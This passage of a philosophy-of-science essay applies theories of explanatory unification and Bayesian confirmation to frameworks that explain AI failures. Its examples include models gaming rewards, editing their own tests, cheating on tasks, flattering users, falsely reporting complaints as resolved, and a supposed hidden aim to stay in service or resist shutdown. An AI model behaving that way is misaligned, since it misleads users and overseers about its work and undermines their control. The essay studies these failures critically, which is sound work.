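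Gijsbers also has a simpler objection. We may know the length of a pole's shadow and nothing about how the pole was made. The pattern that derives the pole's height from its shadow then does give a new conclusion, and Kitcher's comparison works only if we pretend to have all the information. People outside an AI company are often in this position, because they can watch what a model does without knowing what its training rewarded. If they count patterns and conclusions using only what they know, a pattern that derives the reward from the behaviour will look worth adopting. That pattern may well be a good way to find out about the reward, but the count gives them no reason to deny that it also explains the reward.

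Barnes raised a more general problem in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* (1992), which concludes that Kitcher's theory is "intrinsically unable" to account for the direction of explanation. Newton's laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time. An astronomer can use them to calculate the planets' state in a century from their masses, positions and velocities today, or their state today from their state in a century. Every derivation from earlier to later has a counterpart from later to earlier that uses the same laws and the same sort of premises, so the two sets are equally unified. But we ordinarily think the planets' present state explains their future state and not the reverse. Gijsbers uses this problem against the answer about flagpoles by inventing an "end and regression" pattern, which starts from an object's final state and works back through its changes.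 This pattern can't derive final states, but Kitcher's can't derive initial ones, so neither has an advantage.

A unificationist could accept this result and say that fundamental physics has no preferred direction of explanation, which may be right. This reply doesn't help Kitcher, because he claimed that our ordinary judgements about causes follow from unification.

A more promising defence is that the direction of explanation is an empirical matter. How well a pattern unifies depends on what the world is like, and patterns that run in one direction might unify better. If someone drops an ice cube into a warm drink, we can derive that there will be no ice in the glass an hour later. But if we know only that there is no ice in the glass now, we can't derive whether there ever was any. To work backwards, we would need the exact motion of every molecule. If most processes are like this, forward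 patterns will give more conclusions from the kinds of description people actually have. It's unclear how far this defence goes, because some traces are easier to explain backwards than to predict. A footprint on a beach is good evidence that somebody walked there, but hardly anyone could have predicted from the walker's plans where her foot would land.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the direction of explanation has to come from causes. In *Inference, Explanation, and Asymmetry*, Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2018) treat explanations as a kind of inference and claim to handle asymmetry better than causal theories do. Someone judging an AI framework doesn't need to resolve this disagreement, because a developer can find out whether a reward produced a behaviour without first defining causation. But a high score for unification doesn't show that a framework has the direction right,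 so readers need to check the direction separately.

Some explanations only appear to run backwards. In a story by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, somebody explains a tower's height by saying that its builder meant it to cast a shadow of a certain length. Kitcher and the philosopher Wesley Salmon replied that the *desire* for such a shadow, which came before the tower, explains the height. Explanations of trained systems often have this form. "The boat circles because circling scores points" sounds as if an effect explained its own cause. Salmon (1990), in *Scientific Explanation*, endorses an account by Larry Wright that removes the puzzle. On this account, a feature is there because having it led to a certain result in the past. Earlier circling scored points, and training strengthened whatever had scored points, so the boat circles now.

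### A proxy that nobody has seen

In an invented case, a customer-service assistant marks complaints as resolved when they aren't. The company using it doesn't know how the supplier trained it, but one of the company's engineers infers from the behaviour that training must have rewarded the assistant for closing complaints. When a manager asks why the assistant closes unresolved complaints, the engineer answers that its training rewarded closing complaints.

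Rewarding closures could well cause this behaviour, so the explanation runs in the right direction. But the engineer's only evidence for the reward is the behaviour she is using it to explain. Gijsbers summarises Schurz and Lambert's idea of unification as "coherence minus circularity", and this case shows why they exclude circularity. The engineer's beliefs about the assistant now fit together, but she has added one hypothesis to derive one observation.

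Her answer might still be true. A footprint under a broken window may be the only evidence that a burglar stood there, and the burglar still explains the footprint. But people already know how footprints are made and that little else makes them, whereas premature closing has several plausible causes. The assistant may have learned from the records of human staff who closed complaints early to meet their targets, or it may never receive the customers' replies.

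To avoid circular reasoning, the engineer needs evidence for the reward that doesn't come from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The best evidence would be the reward code or the instructions that human raters followed. If the supplier won't share these, it might agree to run its scoring system on conversations that the assistant didn't produce, including some where the complaint is closed but unsolved and some where it is solved but still open. If the closed, unsolved complaints score higher, the reward favours closing complaints over solving them. Saved copies of the model from before reinforcement learning would also help. If they already closed complaints early, the reward did not start the habit. If none of this evidence is available, the engineer can derive a new prediction from her hypothesis, such as that the assistant will split one complaint into several to close them all,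 and test it on records she hasn't looked at yet.

### Good explanations that disunify

Gijsbers argues that a good explanation can make our knowledge *less* unified, so when two explanations both have the direction right, the more unified one may not be the better one. His main example is Max Planck's hypothesis that light comes in separate packets, or quanta. It explained the spectrum of radiation from hot black bodies, but it conflicted with the wave theory of light, which had connected many other results. Almost nobody believed it at first, including Planck. Gijsbers thinks that if Planck had believed it, he would have been right to regard it as a perfectly good explanation. On this view, unification helps us decide what to believe, but it doesn't determine whether a belief explains something.

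A unificationist can reply, correctly, that quantum physics eventually unified far more than it disrupted. But it would be strange if the hypothesis began to explain the spectrum only after physicists had revised the rest of physics to fit it.

Gijsbers also disputes Schurz's account of Peter, the colleague who falls past a third-floor window because the fire brigade is testing a jumping sheet. Schurz finds this explanation satisfying because a fire-brigade test is less in need of explanation than a falling colleague. But if the test guarantees the fall, then the fall is at least as probable as the test. It could also have happened in other ways, since an angry customer might have thrown Peter out of a window, or he might have been trying a new bungee cord. Schurz, however, is asking whether there is a plausible story about how the event could have happened, not how probable it is. Gijsbers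 replies that any such story about the test is also a story about the fall. He thinks we stop asking questions when we hear about the fire brigade simply because we aren't curious about why it is there.

Some good explanations don't use a general law. In one version of Gijsbers's story about the town that a tornado destroyed, the only surviving records are the membership lists of the Rotary and the Luxuriant Flowing Hair Club, and a photograph showing that the Rotary's members were all bald. Their baldness explains why nobody belonged to both clubs, even though it is only an accident that they were all bald.

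So splitting a category of AI failures can be progress. Suppose a company keeps a list of the fake citations its research assistant has produced, and blames all of them on a reward for confident answers. It then discovers that half of them occur when a search tool times out and returns an empty page. The company now needs two explanations, which together require more premises than the original one, but it also knows that changing the reward won't repair the search tool. METR made a real split of this kind when it distinguished o3, which could say what the user wanted, from the boat.

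Splitting a category of failures is useful if the two groups respond to different changes. Splitting it by the day of the week on which the failures happen, for instance, would be useless.

### One equation and many mechanisms

Two failures can fit the same mathematics without having the same cause. A similar problem is well studied in cognitive science, where researchers use Bayesian inference, a method of updating probabilities on new evidence, to model perception, movement, language and much else. Some of them think this range shows how much the Bayesian approach explains. Colombo and Hartmann examine that claim in *Bayesian Cognitive Science, Unification, and Explanation*, using a formula for combining information from two sources.

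Say that a person judges the height of an object by sight and by touch. Sight gives the estimate *A*, with variance *a* (a measure of how much such estimates scatter), and touch gives *B*, with variance *b*. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and the person had no prior expectation about the height, the best combined estimate is

(*bA* + *aB*) / (*a* + *b*).

The more reliable source gets more weight. If sight gives 60 millimetres with variance 1, and touch gives 54 millimetres with variance 2, the combined estimate is (2 × 60 + 1 × 54) / 3 = 58 millimetres. Its variance is 2/3, lower than that of either sense alone.

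Ernst and Banks tested this in 2002 by asking people to judge by sight and touch which of two objects was taller. The more visual noise they added, the more people relied on touch, and the results closely matched the formula. In 2004 Körding and Wolpert found the same pattern in movement. People had to reach for a target without seeing their hand, while a cursor that represented their finger shifted sideways by a random amount. Halfway there, they briefly saw the cursor, often blurred. They combined this glimpse with what they had learned about typical shifts, and gave it less weight the blurrier it was. The formula also works for groups. Sorkin and colleagues had groups of three to ten people decide whether a noisy display contained a signal, and a model that weighted each member by reliability predicted the groups' performance well. It did not predict that performance would tend to fall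 as groups grew, which the researchers attributed to members making less effort.

Colombo and Hartmann argue that the similarity between a committee reaching a decision and one person's brain combining sight and touch is mathematical. Nobody thinks the two work by the same mechanism. The formula applies wherever the errors have the right distribution, whatever produces them. Several of the researchers were careful to separate the mathematics from the mechanism. Knill and Saunders, who studied how people judge the slant of a surface, treated the visual system as a black box.

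*Epistemic Traps* describes flattery and confident falsehoods as "formally isomorphic". If the mathematics is right, one description fits both, but we would need further evidence to show that one feature of training, or one part of the model, produces both.

Correlations between failures don't settle the matter either. Suppose that models which flatter users also tend to tamper with their tests, but that this correlation disappears when we compare models that are equally willing to game a score. This willingness might cause both the flattery and the tampering. Or there might be a chain, in which learning to flatter makes a model more willing to game scores in general, and this leads it to tamper. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, a common cause and a chain can imply the same statistics. But they call for different remedies, because training away the flattery early on would reduce tampering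 only if there is a chain.

### How a shared form can guide the search for a cause

Colombo and Hartmann think a shared form can still be useful. If one formula predicts behaviour in many tasks, researchers can provisionally assume that something in the brain corresponds to its parts, which tells them what to look for. Fetsch and colleagues did this with macaques trained to use sight and their sense of balance to judge whether they were heading left or right. The formula suggested that neurons should add the two signals, weighting each by its reliability. Recordings from single neurons in a brain area that receives both signals fitted this prediction.

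Researchers can also use the formula to work out which features of a mechanism matter. Ma and colleagues asked what neurons would have to be like for simple addition to amount to Bayesian inference, and found that a certain kind of randomness in their firing would be enough. Finally, Colombo and Hartmann think the formula can help researchers decide between rival mechanisms when the data are mixed. Some researchers expect a neuron's response to two senses together to exceed the sum of its responses to each, while Ma's model predicts that it will generally equal the sum. Colombo and Hartmann favour Ma's model on this point because it fits the unifying formula. This last use seems the riskiest, because it assumes that the brain follows the formula. Ma's model later needed revising, because it also predicted that the weights would stay fixed when reliability changed, and in monkeys' neurons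 they changed.

There are two opposing objections to this middle position. The first is that a formula can't narrow the search for a mechanism unless it contains some information about the mechanism. If so, the formula is already a partial mechanistic explanation, and Colombo and Hartmann have separated the two too sharply. The second is that the formula narrows the search less than it seems to. Researchers must choose what in the brain corresponds to each part of the formula, so different models of how neurons combine sight and balance can contradict each other and still fit all the behavioural data. The weights might belong to single neurons or to whole populations, and the combining might happen in one area or another. When a prediction fails, researchers can change one of these choices and keep the formula.

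Someone looking for "the proxy" inside a language model has similar freedom. It might be a particular pattern of internal activity, a tendency spread across the whole network, or only a line in the reward code, outside the model. A framework can guide this search only if its defenders commit to one of these before they look.

### When leaving out the details is right

A defender of abstract principles can reply that details are sometimes irrelevant and that a good explanation leaves them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a gas that expands into a larger container at constant temperature. If the volume doubles, the pressure halves. Nobody could trace all of the roughly 6 × 10²³ molecules in a mole of the gas, but even a complete history of their paths would leave out the fact that a vast number of other paths would have led to the same pressure. The general gas law shows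 this because it relates pressure only to volume, temperature and the amount of gas.

Causal theories also have to leave out irrelevant facts. A cue leaves chalk on a billiard ball, and the ball carries it to the next collision. The balls' masses and velocities help explain where they go afterwards, but the chalk doesn't. Deductions can contain irrelevant facts too, which Salmon called "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". From the true premise that salt touched by a witch's wand dissolves in water, we can deduce that some bewitched salt will dissolve, although the wand has nothing to do with it.

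The best defence of a broad principle such as Goodhart's law is that it leaves out details that make no difference to the failure. Suppose that robot arms, game-playing agents and language models all start exploiting a faulty score as soon as their search can reach an error in it, regardless of the task, the size of the network or the learning algorithm. Adding those details would then make the explanation worse, and a critic would be wrong to ask for them.

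But the defence depends on the factual claim that the omitted details make no difference. Physicists have good evidence for this claim about the gas. For AI failures, researchers have to test it by varying the details and seeing whether the result stays the same. Some details probably do matter. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models gamed their instructions more after further reinforcement learning, which suggests that an explanation should include how much of that training a model has had.

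Whether a cause explains a failure also depends on what we are asking. Van Fraassen points out that "Why is this conductor warped?" can mean why this one is warped and another isn't, or why it is warped now when it used to be straight. Similarly, loose checks may explain why language models cheat at all on a set of office tasks, but they can't explain why Grok 4 cheats more than other models, because all the models faced the same checks.

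### Salmon's reconciliation

Salmon is best known for his work on causal mechanisms, but he came to think that causal and unifying explanations complement each other. In one of his examples, a boy on a plane is holding a helium balloon, which moves forwards when the plane accelerates for take-off. The causal explanation is that the rear wall of the cabin pushes on the air, making it denser at the back, and the balloon moves towards the thinner air in front. The unifying explanation appeals to Einstein's principle that acceleration is equivalent to a gravitational field. Helium balloons rise against gravity, so in an accelerating plane they move forwards. Salmon thinks that both explanations are legitimate and that which one to give depends on the audience.

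In another example, a mother leaves her baby in a carriage on a smooth, level floor, with the brakes on. When she comes back, the baby has moved it by rocking and bouncing. A second mother, who knows some physics, advises her to leave the brakes *off*, and next time the carriage hardly moves. Conservation of momentum explains this more easily than adding up every force between the baby and the carriage, though that would also work in principle. With the brakes off, almost nothing connects the carriage to the floor horizontally, so the baby has almost nothing outside the carriage to push against. This example is especially relevant to engineers because the second mother could work out what to change without tracing the individual forces.

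Salmon doesn't claim that both kinds of explanation are always available. He thinks quantum mechanics unifies a great deal but gives no causal mechanism for certain correlations between distant particles. He also mentions a suggestion by his student Kenneth Gemes that philosophers might stop looking for one definition of explanation and instead list the virtues a theory can have. We could then say that a theory does well on unification and badly on mechanism without deciding whether it counts as explanatory.

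This seems a sensible way to treat AI frameworks, but Salmon's examples are unusually favourable to unification. Physicists had confirmed the conservation of momentum in many other ways before anyone applied it to a baby carriage. Critics of an AI framework often doubt that its principle has any support beyond the cases it groups, and saying that unification complements causal explanation doesn't answer this doubt.

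### A change that should affect every case

A reader can test both the direction of an explanation and whether the cases share a cause by asking the framework's defender to name a change that would alter all the grouped cases if the principle is right.

The request draws on the philosopher James Woodward, who connects explanation with information people can use to manipulate and control things. His idea gives the right answer for the flagpole, because sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip doesn't change the pole's height. Similarly, rewriting the boat's reward and retraining the boat should change how it races, whereas fencing off the lagoon would change its route but not its reward.

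A test for a shared cause has to make the same change in every case. "Fix the reward" is too vague, since it means something different for bricks, boats and summaries. A defender of Goodhart's law could instead propose reducing the amount of optimisation. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of four attempts rather than of four hundred, the gap between the score and the real quality should shrink in all three tasks. For instrumental convergence, the change might be providing a replacement that will finish the system's work. If systems resist being switched off because their goals require them to keep working, they should resist less once a replacement is ready, whether they manage traffic or run a warehouse.

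The change also has to be selective. Turning off the computers would end every failure without explaining any of them. So the defender should name a failure that is outside the group and that the change won't affect. For example, a model that misreads blurred digits should still misread them when the developer chooses between fewer attempts.

The evidence is even stronger if the change can be undone. In Salmon's example of the peppered moth, pollution around Liverpool darkened the tree bark, and dark moths became more common than pale ones because predators found the dark ones harder to see. When the air became cleaner, the bark grew lighter and the pale moths began to return. A developer who can make a failure disappear by changing the reward, and bring it back by restoring the old one, has similar evidence that the reward causes it.

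Sometimes a change affects only part of the group. If less optimisation stops the boat from circling and the robot arm from flipping bricks, but a language model still retrieves stored answers just as often, the defender should remove the language model from the group and look for a different cause.

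## Checking whether unification counts as evidence

Outsiders can rarely retrain a company's model to see whether one change affects every failure in a group, so they usually have to judge a framework by how well it fits known failures. Its defenders may cite the number of failures it fits as evidence for it. The strength of this evidence depends on how probable the failures would have been if the framework were wrong.

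### Explanatory if true

Suppose someone proposes that a language model makes up summaries, flatters its users and edits its own tests because it secretly aims to stay in service for as long as possible. This would explain all three habits if it were true, but the same is true of many false stories. Adding to a story can make it explain more. For instance, adding that the model hides its aim would explain why nobody has found it. But the addition can't make the story more probable, and usually makes it less probable, because it is one more claim that could be false.

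The ancient astronomer Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre of the universe, knew that the planets' motions are connected with the sun's. As Myrvold (2016) points out in *On the Evidential Import of Unification*, he was therefore in a position to see how much a sun-centred system would explain. But Ptolemy also accepted Aristotle's physics and thought that observations on Earth rule out a spinning Earth. Given those beliefs, it was reasonable for him to find sun-centred systems improbable.

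Explanatory power can still be a good reason to work on a hypothesis. A company might sensibly pay to search for the hidden aim even if it thinks the chance of finding one is 1 in 50, because the discovery would matter so much. Myrvold suspects that philosophers confuse this kind of reason with evidence partly because their term "theory choice" can mean choosing what to work on or choosing what to believe.

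### Myrvold's measure

Unification sometimes makes a hypothesis more credible, and Myrvold's earlier paper, *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003), explains when. It uses Bayesian probabilities, which represent how confident a person is justified in being. Myrvold doesn't assume that there is one correct set of probabilities, but he thinks some are more reasonable than others.

Let *P*(*H*) be the probability of a hypothesis *H* before some evidence *E* comes in, and *P*(*H*|*E*) its probability afterwards. One common measure of how much *E* supports *H* is

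log₂ [*P*(*H*|*E*) / *P*(*H*)].

The result is in bits. Evidence that doubles the probability of *H* gives it 1 bit of support, evidence that doesn't change the probability gives 0, and evidence that lowers it gives a negative number. By Bayes' theorem, the fraction inside the brackets equals *P*(*E*|*H*) / *P*(*E*), so evidence supports *H* if it is more probable given *H* than it is overall.

Now suppose there are two pieces of evidence, *E*₁ and *E*₂. If they are independent, the probability of getting both is the product of their separate probabilities. If seeing one makes the other more probable, the probability of getting both is higher than the product. We can write the size of this effect as a ratio, once assuming *H* and once without assuming it:

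*a* = *P*(*E*₁ and *E*₂|*H*) / [*P*(*E*₁|*H*) *P*(*E*₂|*H*)]

*b* = *P*(*E*₁ and *E*₂) / [*P*(*E*₁) *P*(*E*₂)]

The support from both pieces together depends on *P*(*E*₁ and *E*₂|*H*) / *P*(*E*₁ and *E*₂). Using the definitions of *a* and *b* to replace the top and the bottom turns this fraction into

[*P*(*E*₁|*H*) / *P*(*E*₁)] × [*P*(*E*₂|*H*) / *P*(*E*₂)] × (*a* / *b*).

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. The first two terms are the support that *H* gets from *E*₁ alone and from *E*₂ alone. What remains is log₂ *a* − log₂ *b*, which Myrvold calls *U*:

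support from both = support from *E*₁ + support from *E*₂ + *U*.

*U* is positive when each of the two pieces of evidence provides more information about the other if we assume *H* than if we don't. The same reasoning works for any number of pieces, and it doesn't require a separate rule that prefers unified theories or an assumption that nature is simple.

### An invented example with two failures

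The numbers in this example are invented. A tester is about to examine a model for two failures: making up a summary when a file is missing (*E*₁) and editing its own tests (*E*₂). *H* is the hypothesis that the two failures have a shared source, and the tester gives it a probability of 0.5. Each failure has a probability of 0.3 whether or not *H* is true. If *H* is true, the probability of finding both is 0.25. If *H* is false, the failures are independent, so the probability of finding both is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

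Finding the made-up summary alone, without yet checking for the other failure, tells the tester nothing about *H*, because it is equally probable either way. The same goes for the edited tests. But if she finds both, the probability of *H* becomes

(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.09) = 0.125 / 0.17 ≈ 0.74.

To get *U*, she calculates *a* as 0.25 / 0.09 ≈ 2.78 and *b* as 0.17 / 0.09 ≈ 1.89. So *U* is log₂ 2.78 − log₂ 1.89, or about 0.56 bits. This equals all the support for *H*, log₂ (0.735 / 0.5), since neither failure supports *H* alone.

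The starting probability still matters. A tester who started at 0.1 would end at about 0.24 after seeing the same two failures, and would be right to think *H* is probably false even though the evidence supports it.

*H* could also have lost support:

| What the tester finds | Probability if *H* is true | Probability if *H* is false | Probability of *H* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both failures | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
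| Exactly one | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

A model with only one of the two failures would be strong evidence that they don't share a source, and a model with neither would be weak evidence that they do. Catalogues of AI failures don't usually record what a system did right, so they don't show how often one failure occurs without the other.

The calculation also assumes that the tester chose the model without knowing what she would find. If a colleague gave her this model *because* it had both failures, she was certain to find both whether or not *H* is true, so finding them isn't evidence for *H*. The same problem affects lists of examples collected to illustrate a principle. A list of sixty cases of specification gaming shows that such cases exist, but the fact that all sixty are specification gaming isn't evidence for anything, since the collectors left out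 everything else.

### A framework that only renames the list

In this example, the *list* is the claim that the failures are independent, each with a probability of 0.3. Somebody could add a third hypothesis, a framework that classifies both failures as "proxy exploitation", without claiming that a model with one is any more likely to have the other. The framework would then give each failure a probability of 0.3 and both together 0.09, as the list does.

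When the tester finds both failures, she multiplies the odds between the framework and the list by 0.09 / 0.09, which is 1. If she thought the two equally probable before, she should still think so. Sixty more failures would also leave the odds unchanged, because each would multiply them by 1. The same is true if the list records failures that have already happened, because those failures then have a probability of 1 under both the list and the framework.

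The framework is hardly a rival to the list, because it makes the same predictions in different words. It becomes a rival if its defender adds that models which exploit one proxy tend to exploit others. Finding both failures in the same model would then support the framework over the list, but finding only one would count against it.

### The planets

Myrvold's main historical example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy and Copernicus's. Seen from Earth, Mars takes 1.88 years to travel round the sky. About every 2.14 years it seems to stop, move backwards for a while and then move forward again.

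In Ptolemy's system, Mars moves on a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre travels along a larger circle around the Earth. Mars seems to go backwards when its motion on the small circle outweighs the motion along the large one. An astronomer can choose the speed on the small circle freely, so knowing the 1.88 years doesn't help him predict the 2.14. In Copernicus's system, Mars seems to go backwards when the Earth overtakes it. The Earth takes one year to go round the sun and Mars takes 1.88, so the Earth must overtake Mars every 1 / (1 − 1/1.88) ≈ 2.14 years. Given the Copernican hypothesis, either figure determines the other, so *U* is large.

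People have often called Copernicus's system simpler. His follower Rheticus argued that God, like a good clockmaker, would not include an unnecessary wheel. The historian Thomas Kuhn replied that both systems ended up needing over thirty circles and that choosing between them could only be a matter of taste. Myrvold thinks this conclusion is premature, because the connection between the two figures is evidence for Copernicus however many circles he used.

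Ptolemy knew about the connection and built it into his system by tying every planet's small circle to the sun. In this strengthened version, each figure is just as informative about the other, so the two figures support it as much as they support Copernicus. But it is only one special case of the general Ptolemaic idea, and nobody had a reason to expect that case before seeing the figures. It therefore starts with a much lower probability, and its probability is still much lower after the figures are taken into account, unless Copernicus's idea was itself very improbable at the start. Similarly, a framework that needs a separate adjustment for each failure has to start with a lower probability.

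The evidence about Mars doesn't decide between Copernicus's system and Tycho Brahe's, in which the planets go round the sun while the sun goes round the Earth. Both systems connect the two figures equally well. Likewise, if two frameworks make the AI failures in a set equally informative about one another, a reader needs other evidence to choose between the frameworks.

Newton's argument about gravity shows how a vague hypothesis loses this kind of support. Two facts about the planets seem unrelated. Their orbits keep almost the same orientation from one revolution to the next, and their periods grow as the 3/2 power of their distances from the sun. Suppose that a single force pulls all the planets towards the sun and varies as some power of the distance. The steady orbits then imply that the power is −2, which implies the rule about the periods. If the force varies with distance in *some*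 way, with no way more probable than another, the steady orbits give no information about the periods. The hypothesis that some proxy or other went wrong in each AI failure is vague in much the same way.

### Mutual information and common origin

In the 2016 paper, Myrvold distinguishes two senses of unification. A hypothesis achieves *mutual information unification*, which *U* measures, when it makes separate pieces of evidence more informative about each other. It achieves *common origin unification* when it traces separate phenomena to one cause or some other shared source. The two often occur together, as they do for Copernicus, but they don't have to.

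He illustrates the difference with coins. Somebody shows you two records of ten coin flips, and both read HHHTTHTHHT. One hypothesis is that both records report the same ten flips of one fair coin. Another is that they report separate flips of two fair coins. On the one-coin hypothesis, the second record is bound to match the first. On the two-coin hypothesis, the chance of a match is 1 in 1,024, because that is the probability of any particular sequence of ten flips. So the two records together support the one-coin hypothesis over the two-coin hypothesis by a factor of 1,024.

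A third hypothesis is that there were two coins and their results happened to match. Although this gives the records no common origin, it makes the second record as predictable from the first as the one-coin hypothesis does, so the records increase its probability by the same factor. But it started out 1,024 times less probable than the two-coin hypothesis, of which it is a part, so the increase only makes the two equally probable.

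Myrvold concludes that only mutual information unification adds support. The probabilities of the evidence determine how much a Bayesian's confidence should change, and *U* already includes everything a common origin contributes to them. Adding further support because a hypothesis gives a satisfying common origin would violate Bayes' theorem.

If we already know that a patient has a certain disease, learning that he has one of its symptoms may not make another more probable. Because a common cause can leave its effects independent in this way, it may seem that finding one couldn't increase *U*. We can solve this problem by separating the claim that a cause *can* produce both effects from the claim that it is *present* in a particular case.

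The invented numbers about the two failures illustrate this. Let *H* now be the claim that a certain training flaw produces both failures and that 36 percent of models like this one have it. A model with the flaw shows each failure with a probability of 5/6, independently of the other, and a model without the flaw shows neither. Each failure then has a probability of 0.36 × 5/6 = 0.3, and the probability of both is 0.36 × 25/36 = 0.25, as before. If the tester knows only *H* and finds one failure, she can infer that the model has the flaw, and the probability of the other failure increases from 0.3 to 5/6. If she already knows that the model has the flaw, the probability of the other failure is 5/6 whether or not she finds the first.

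### Lange's stapled theories and the replies

According to *Unification and Surprise* (Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, 2025), the philosopher Marc Lange argued in a 2004 reply to Myrvold's 2003 account that its measure makes support too easy to get in some cases and too hard in others. It is too easy because someone could combine two unrelated theories and still get support for unifying the evidence, although the result unifies nothing in the ordinary sense.

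Lange's example from physics is Einstein's hypothesis that light comes in quanta, which connected several apparently unrelated phenomena. The alternative hypothesis that light does not come in quanta but, by coincidence, always behaves as if it did makes the phenomena just as informative about each other. Yet Lange thinks the phenomena support Einstein's hypothesis more, because it explains them.

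Schupbach (2005), in *On a Bayesian Analysis of the Virtue of Unification*, defended Myrvold. He proved that Myrvold's account and a separate one by Timothy McGrew rest on the same inequality. He also examined five supposed counterexamples and argued that they help clarify what unification is by separating it from ideas that people confuse with it. According to Castellani and colleagues, both he and Myrvold accept that the stapled theories get support on this account, and reply that this seems wrong only to someone who already assumes that unification must be explanatory to count as evidence.

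Myrvold adds that "support" is ambiguous. If Lange means that we should end up much more confident in Einstein's hypothesis than in the coincidence, a Bayesian agrees, because the coincidence was so improbable to begin with. If he means that the phenomena should *increase* our confidence in Einstein's hypothesis by a larger factor than our confidence in the coincidence, Bayes' theorem doesn't allow it. To defend this second claim, Lange would have to identify a difference between people and ideal Bayesians that makes it reasonable for people to update differently.

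People are bad at estimating probabilities. The philosopher Peter Lipton suggested that we often do better by asking which hypothesis would explain the evidence best, and using the answer in place of a calculation we can't easily do. Myrvold accepts this as a rule of thumb, but thinks we should use the probabilities to correct it when the two disagree and the answer matters. An engineer who feels that a framework makes sense of everything at once may well have noticed a real connection, and should then work out what that connection predicts.

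### Blanchard's two diseases

Lange's other complaint is that Myrvold's measure, *U*, sometimes gives too little credit. In the example that Blanchard (2018) discusses in *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification*, Jones has pleuritis (an inflammation around the lungs) and a rash across his face. Lupus can cause both, but Jones might instead have flu, which caused the pleuritis, and Bloom's syndrome, which caused the rash. The symptoms are independent given either diagnosis, so *U* doesn't favour one over the other. Yet lupus seems the better diagnosis, because a single disease explains both symptoms.

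Blanchard answers that the advantage lies in the probabilities we should assign before looking at the symptoms. Suppose each disease has a probability of 1 in 100 and makes its symptoms equally likely. If flu and Bloom's syndrome are unrelated, the chance of having both is 1 in 10,000, so lupus is 100 times more probable than the pair, both before and after the doctor sees the symptoms.

He divides the starting probability of a diagnosis into parts that resemble Myrvold's. On a logarithmic scale, this probability is the sum of the starting probabilities of the separate explanations of each symptom, plus a term for how much those explanations support each other. For lupus, the two explanations are the same, so each guarantees the other. For flu and Bloom's syndrome, the support term is zero. The preference for a common origin therefore follows from the ordinary rules of probability. Lipton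 had also suggested giving unifying hypotheses higher starting probabilities, but as a constraint added to those rules.

The preference depends on the individual causes being about equally probable. If lupus were very rare and the other two diseases common, a doctor should prefer the pair, as Myrvold points out about a similar case. Frameworks for AI failures often compare one unusual cause with several ordinary ones. Suppose a hidden aim has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a loose format check and a badly written test are independent, each with a probability of 1 in 10. If the hidden aim and the pair of ordinary faults make the observed failures equally likely, the pair is ten times as probable.

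Blanchard claims less for his proposal than Castellani and colleagues, who present it as a way to favour real explanations over coincidences. He compares the law that all gases obey Boyle's formula with the claim that they obey it by coincidence. The explanations of two gases' pressures support each other at least as much when both appeal to the coincidence as when both appeal to the law, so this mutual support doesn't favour the law. We should still start with much less confidence in the coincidence, but only because such a large coincidence is improbable. Blanchard grants that his account doesn't save Lange's thesis, but he thinks this is an acceptable drawback.

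### When finding a unified theory is surprising

Castellani and colleagues think Myrvold has left out some evidence, namely the fact that a unified theory could be found at all. Suppose scientists don't expect any single theory to cover their data from two very different areas, but then they find one. A good explanation of why the data allow this is that the viable theory really is unified. A viable theory is one that agrees with all the data anyone could collect in the area. If the scientists also look hard for other unified theories and find none, they have some reason to believe the one they found.

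Let *u* be the probability, before anyone finds a unified theory, that the correct theory is unified. Let *s* be the probability that some unified theory would fit the existing data even if the correct theory were *not* unified. Once the scientists find a unified theory, the probability that the correct theory is unified becomes

*u* / [*u* + (1 − *u*)*s*].

If *s* is 1, a unified theory was bound to exist either way, so finding one leaves the probability at *u*. The smaller *s* is, the more the discovery counts as evidence. In a toy example, Castellani and colleagues set *u* at 2/11, or about 0.18. If *s* is 0.1, the probability that the theory found is correct becomes 0.66, even after allowing for the chance that another unified theory exists.

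They also apply this to grand unified theories in physics, which describe three of the fundamental forces as aspects of one. Such a theory can work only if the known particles form certain patterns. They do, although by one estimate only about 3 percent of possible sets of particles would. A physicist who began with a probability of 0.03 for grand unification would raise it to 0.49 after this discovery.

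Myrvold could object that this adds no new kind of support. Someone who could see every logical consequence of the data would know in advance which theories fit the data, and so wouldn't be surprised to find one. Castellani and colleagues accept that their agent isn't logically omniscient and that the effect depends on giving unified theories more initial probability than a random choice among all possible theories would. But real scientists don't know in advance which theories they will be able to construct. This seems to be the kind of difference between people and ideal Bayesians that Myrvold asked for, although it makes surprise, rather than explanatory power itself, count as evidence.

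### Conspiracy theories and flexible principles

Conspiracy theories are good at attributing many events to a common origin. A believer may feel that a theory connecting a bank failure, a plane crash and an election must contain some truth. If proposing a common origin counted as evidence by itself, that would be reasonable, at least for a well-made conspiracy theory.

Castellani and colleagues argue that the believer sets *s* too low. The believer is surprised that everything fits because they don't realise how easy such theories are to build. The theorist can add conspirators, give them new motives, and treat missing evidence as proof of a cover-up. Some theory of this kind would therefore fit almost any set of events, whether or not anyone had conspired, so *s* is close to 1. If we set *s* at 0.95 and keep *u* at 0.18, finding the theory raises the probability only to 0.19.

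Respectable theories can have the same weakness. Some archaeologists and linguists have attributed the spread of the Indo-European languages to farmers from Anatolia, and others to horse riders from the steppe. Either theory would explain both the spread of the languages and another great change in prehistory. Recent genetic evidence has made both theories more doubtful and may point to a more complicated history. Castellani and colleagues think that researchers should have been wary from the start, because the data were loose enough that someone was likely to find a unified story that fitted them. The fact that researchers found two such stories seems to support this.

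The loose version of Goodhart's law unifies failures spuriously, because it is flexible enough to fit almost any of them. Fitting it to sixty failures therefore hardly changes how confident we should be that they share a source. A strict version could easily have missed many of the sixty, so fitting them would be much stronger evidence. It also matters when several frameworks explain the same failures. For example, the proxy gap and *Epistemic Traps* both account for flattery, in different terms. This doesn't make either of them wrong, but it does suggest that accounts which cover flattery along with other failures aren't very hard to construct.

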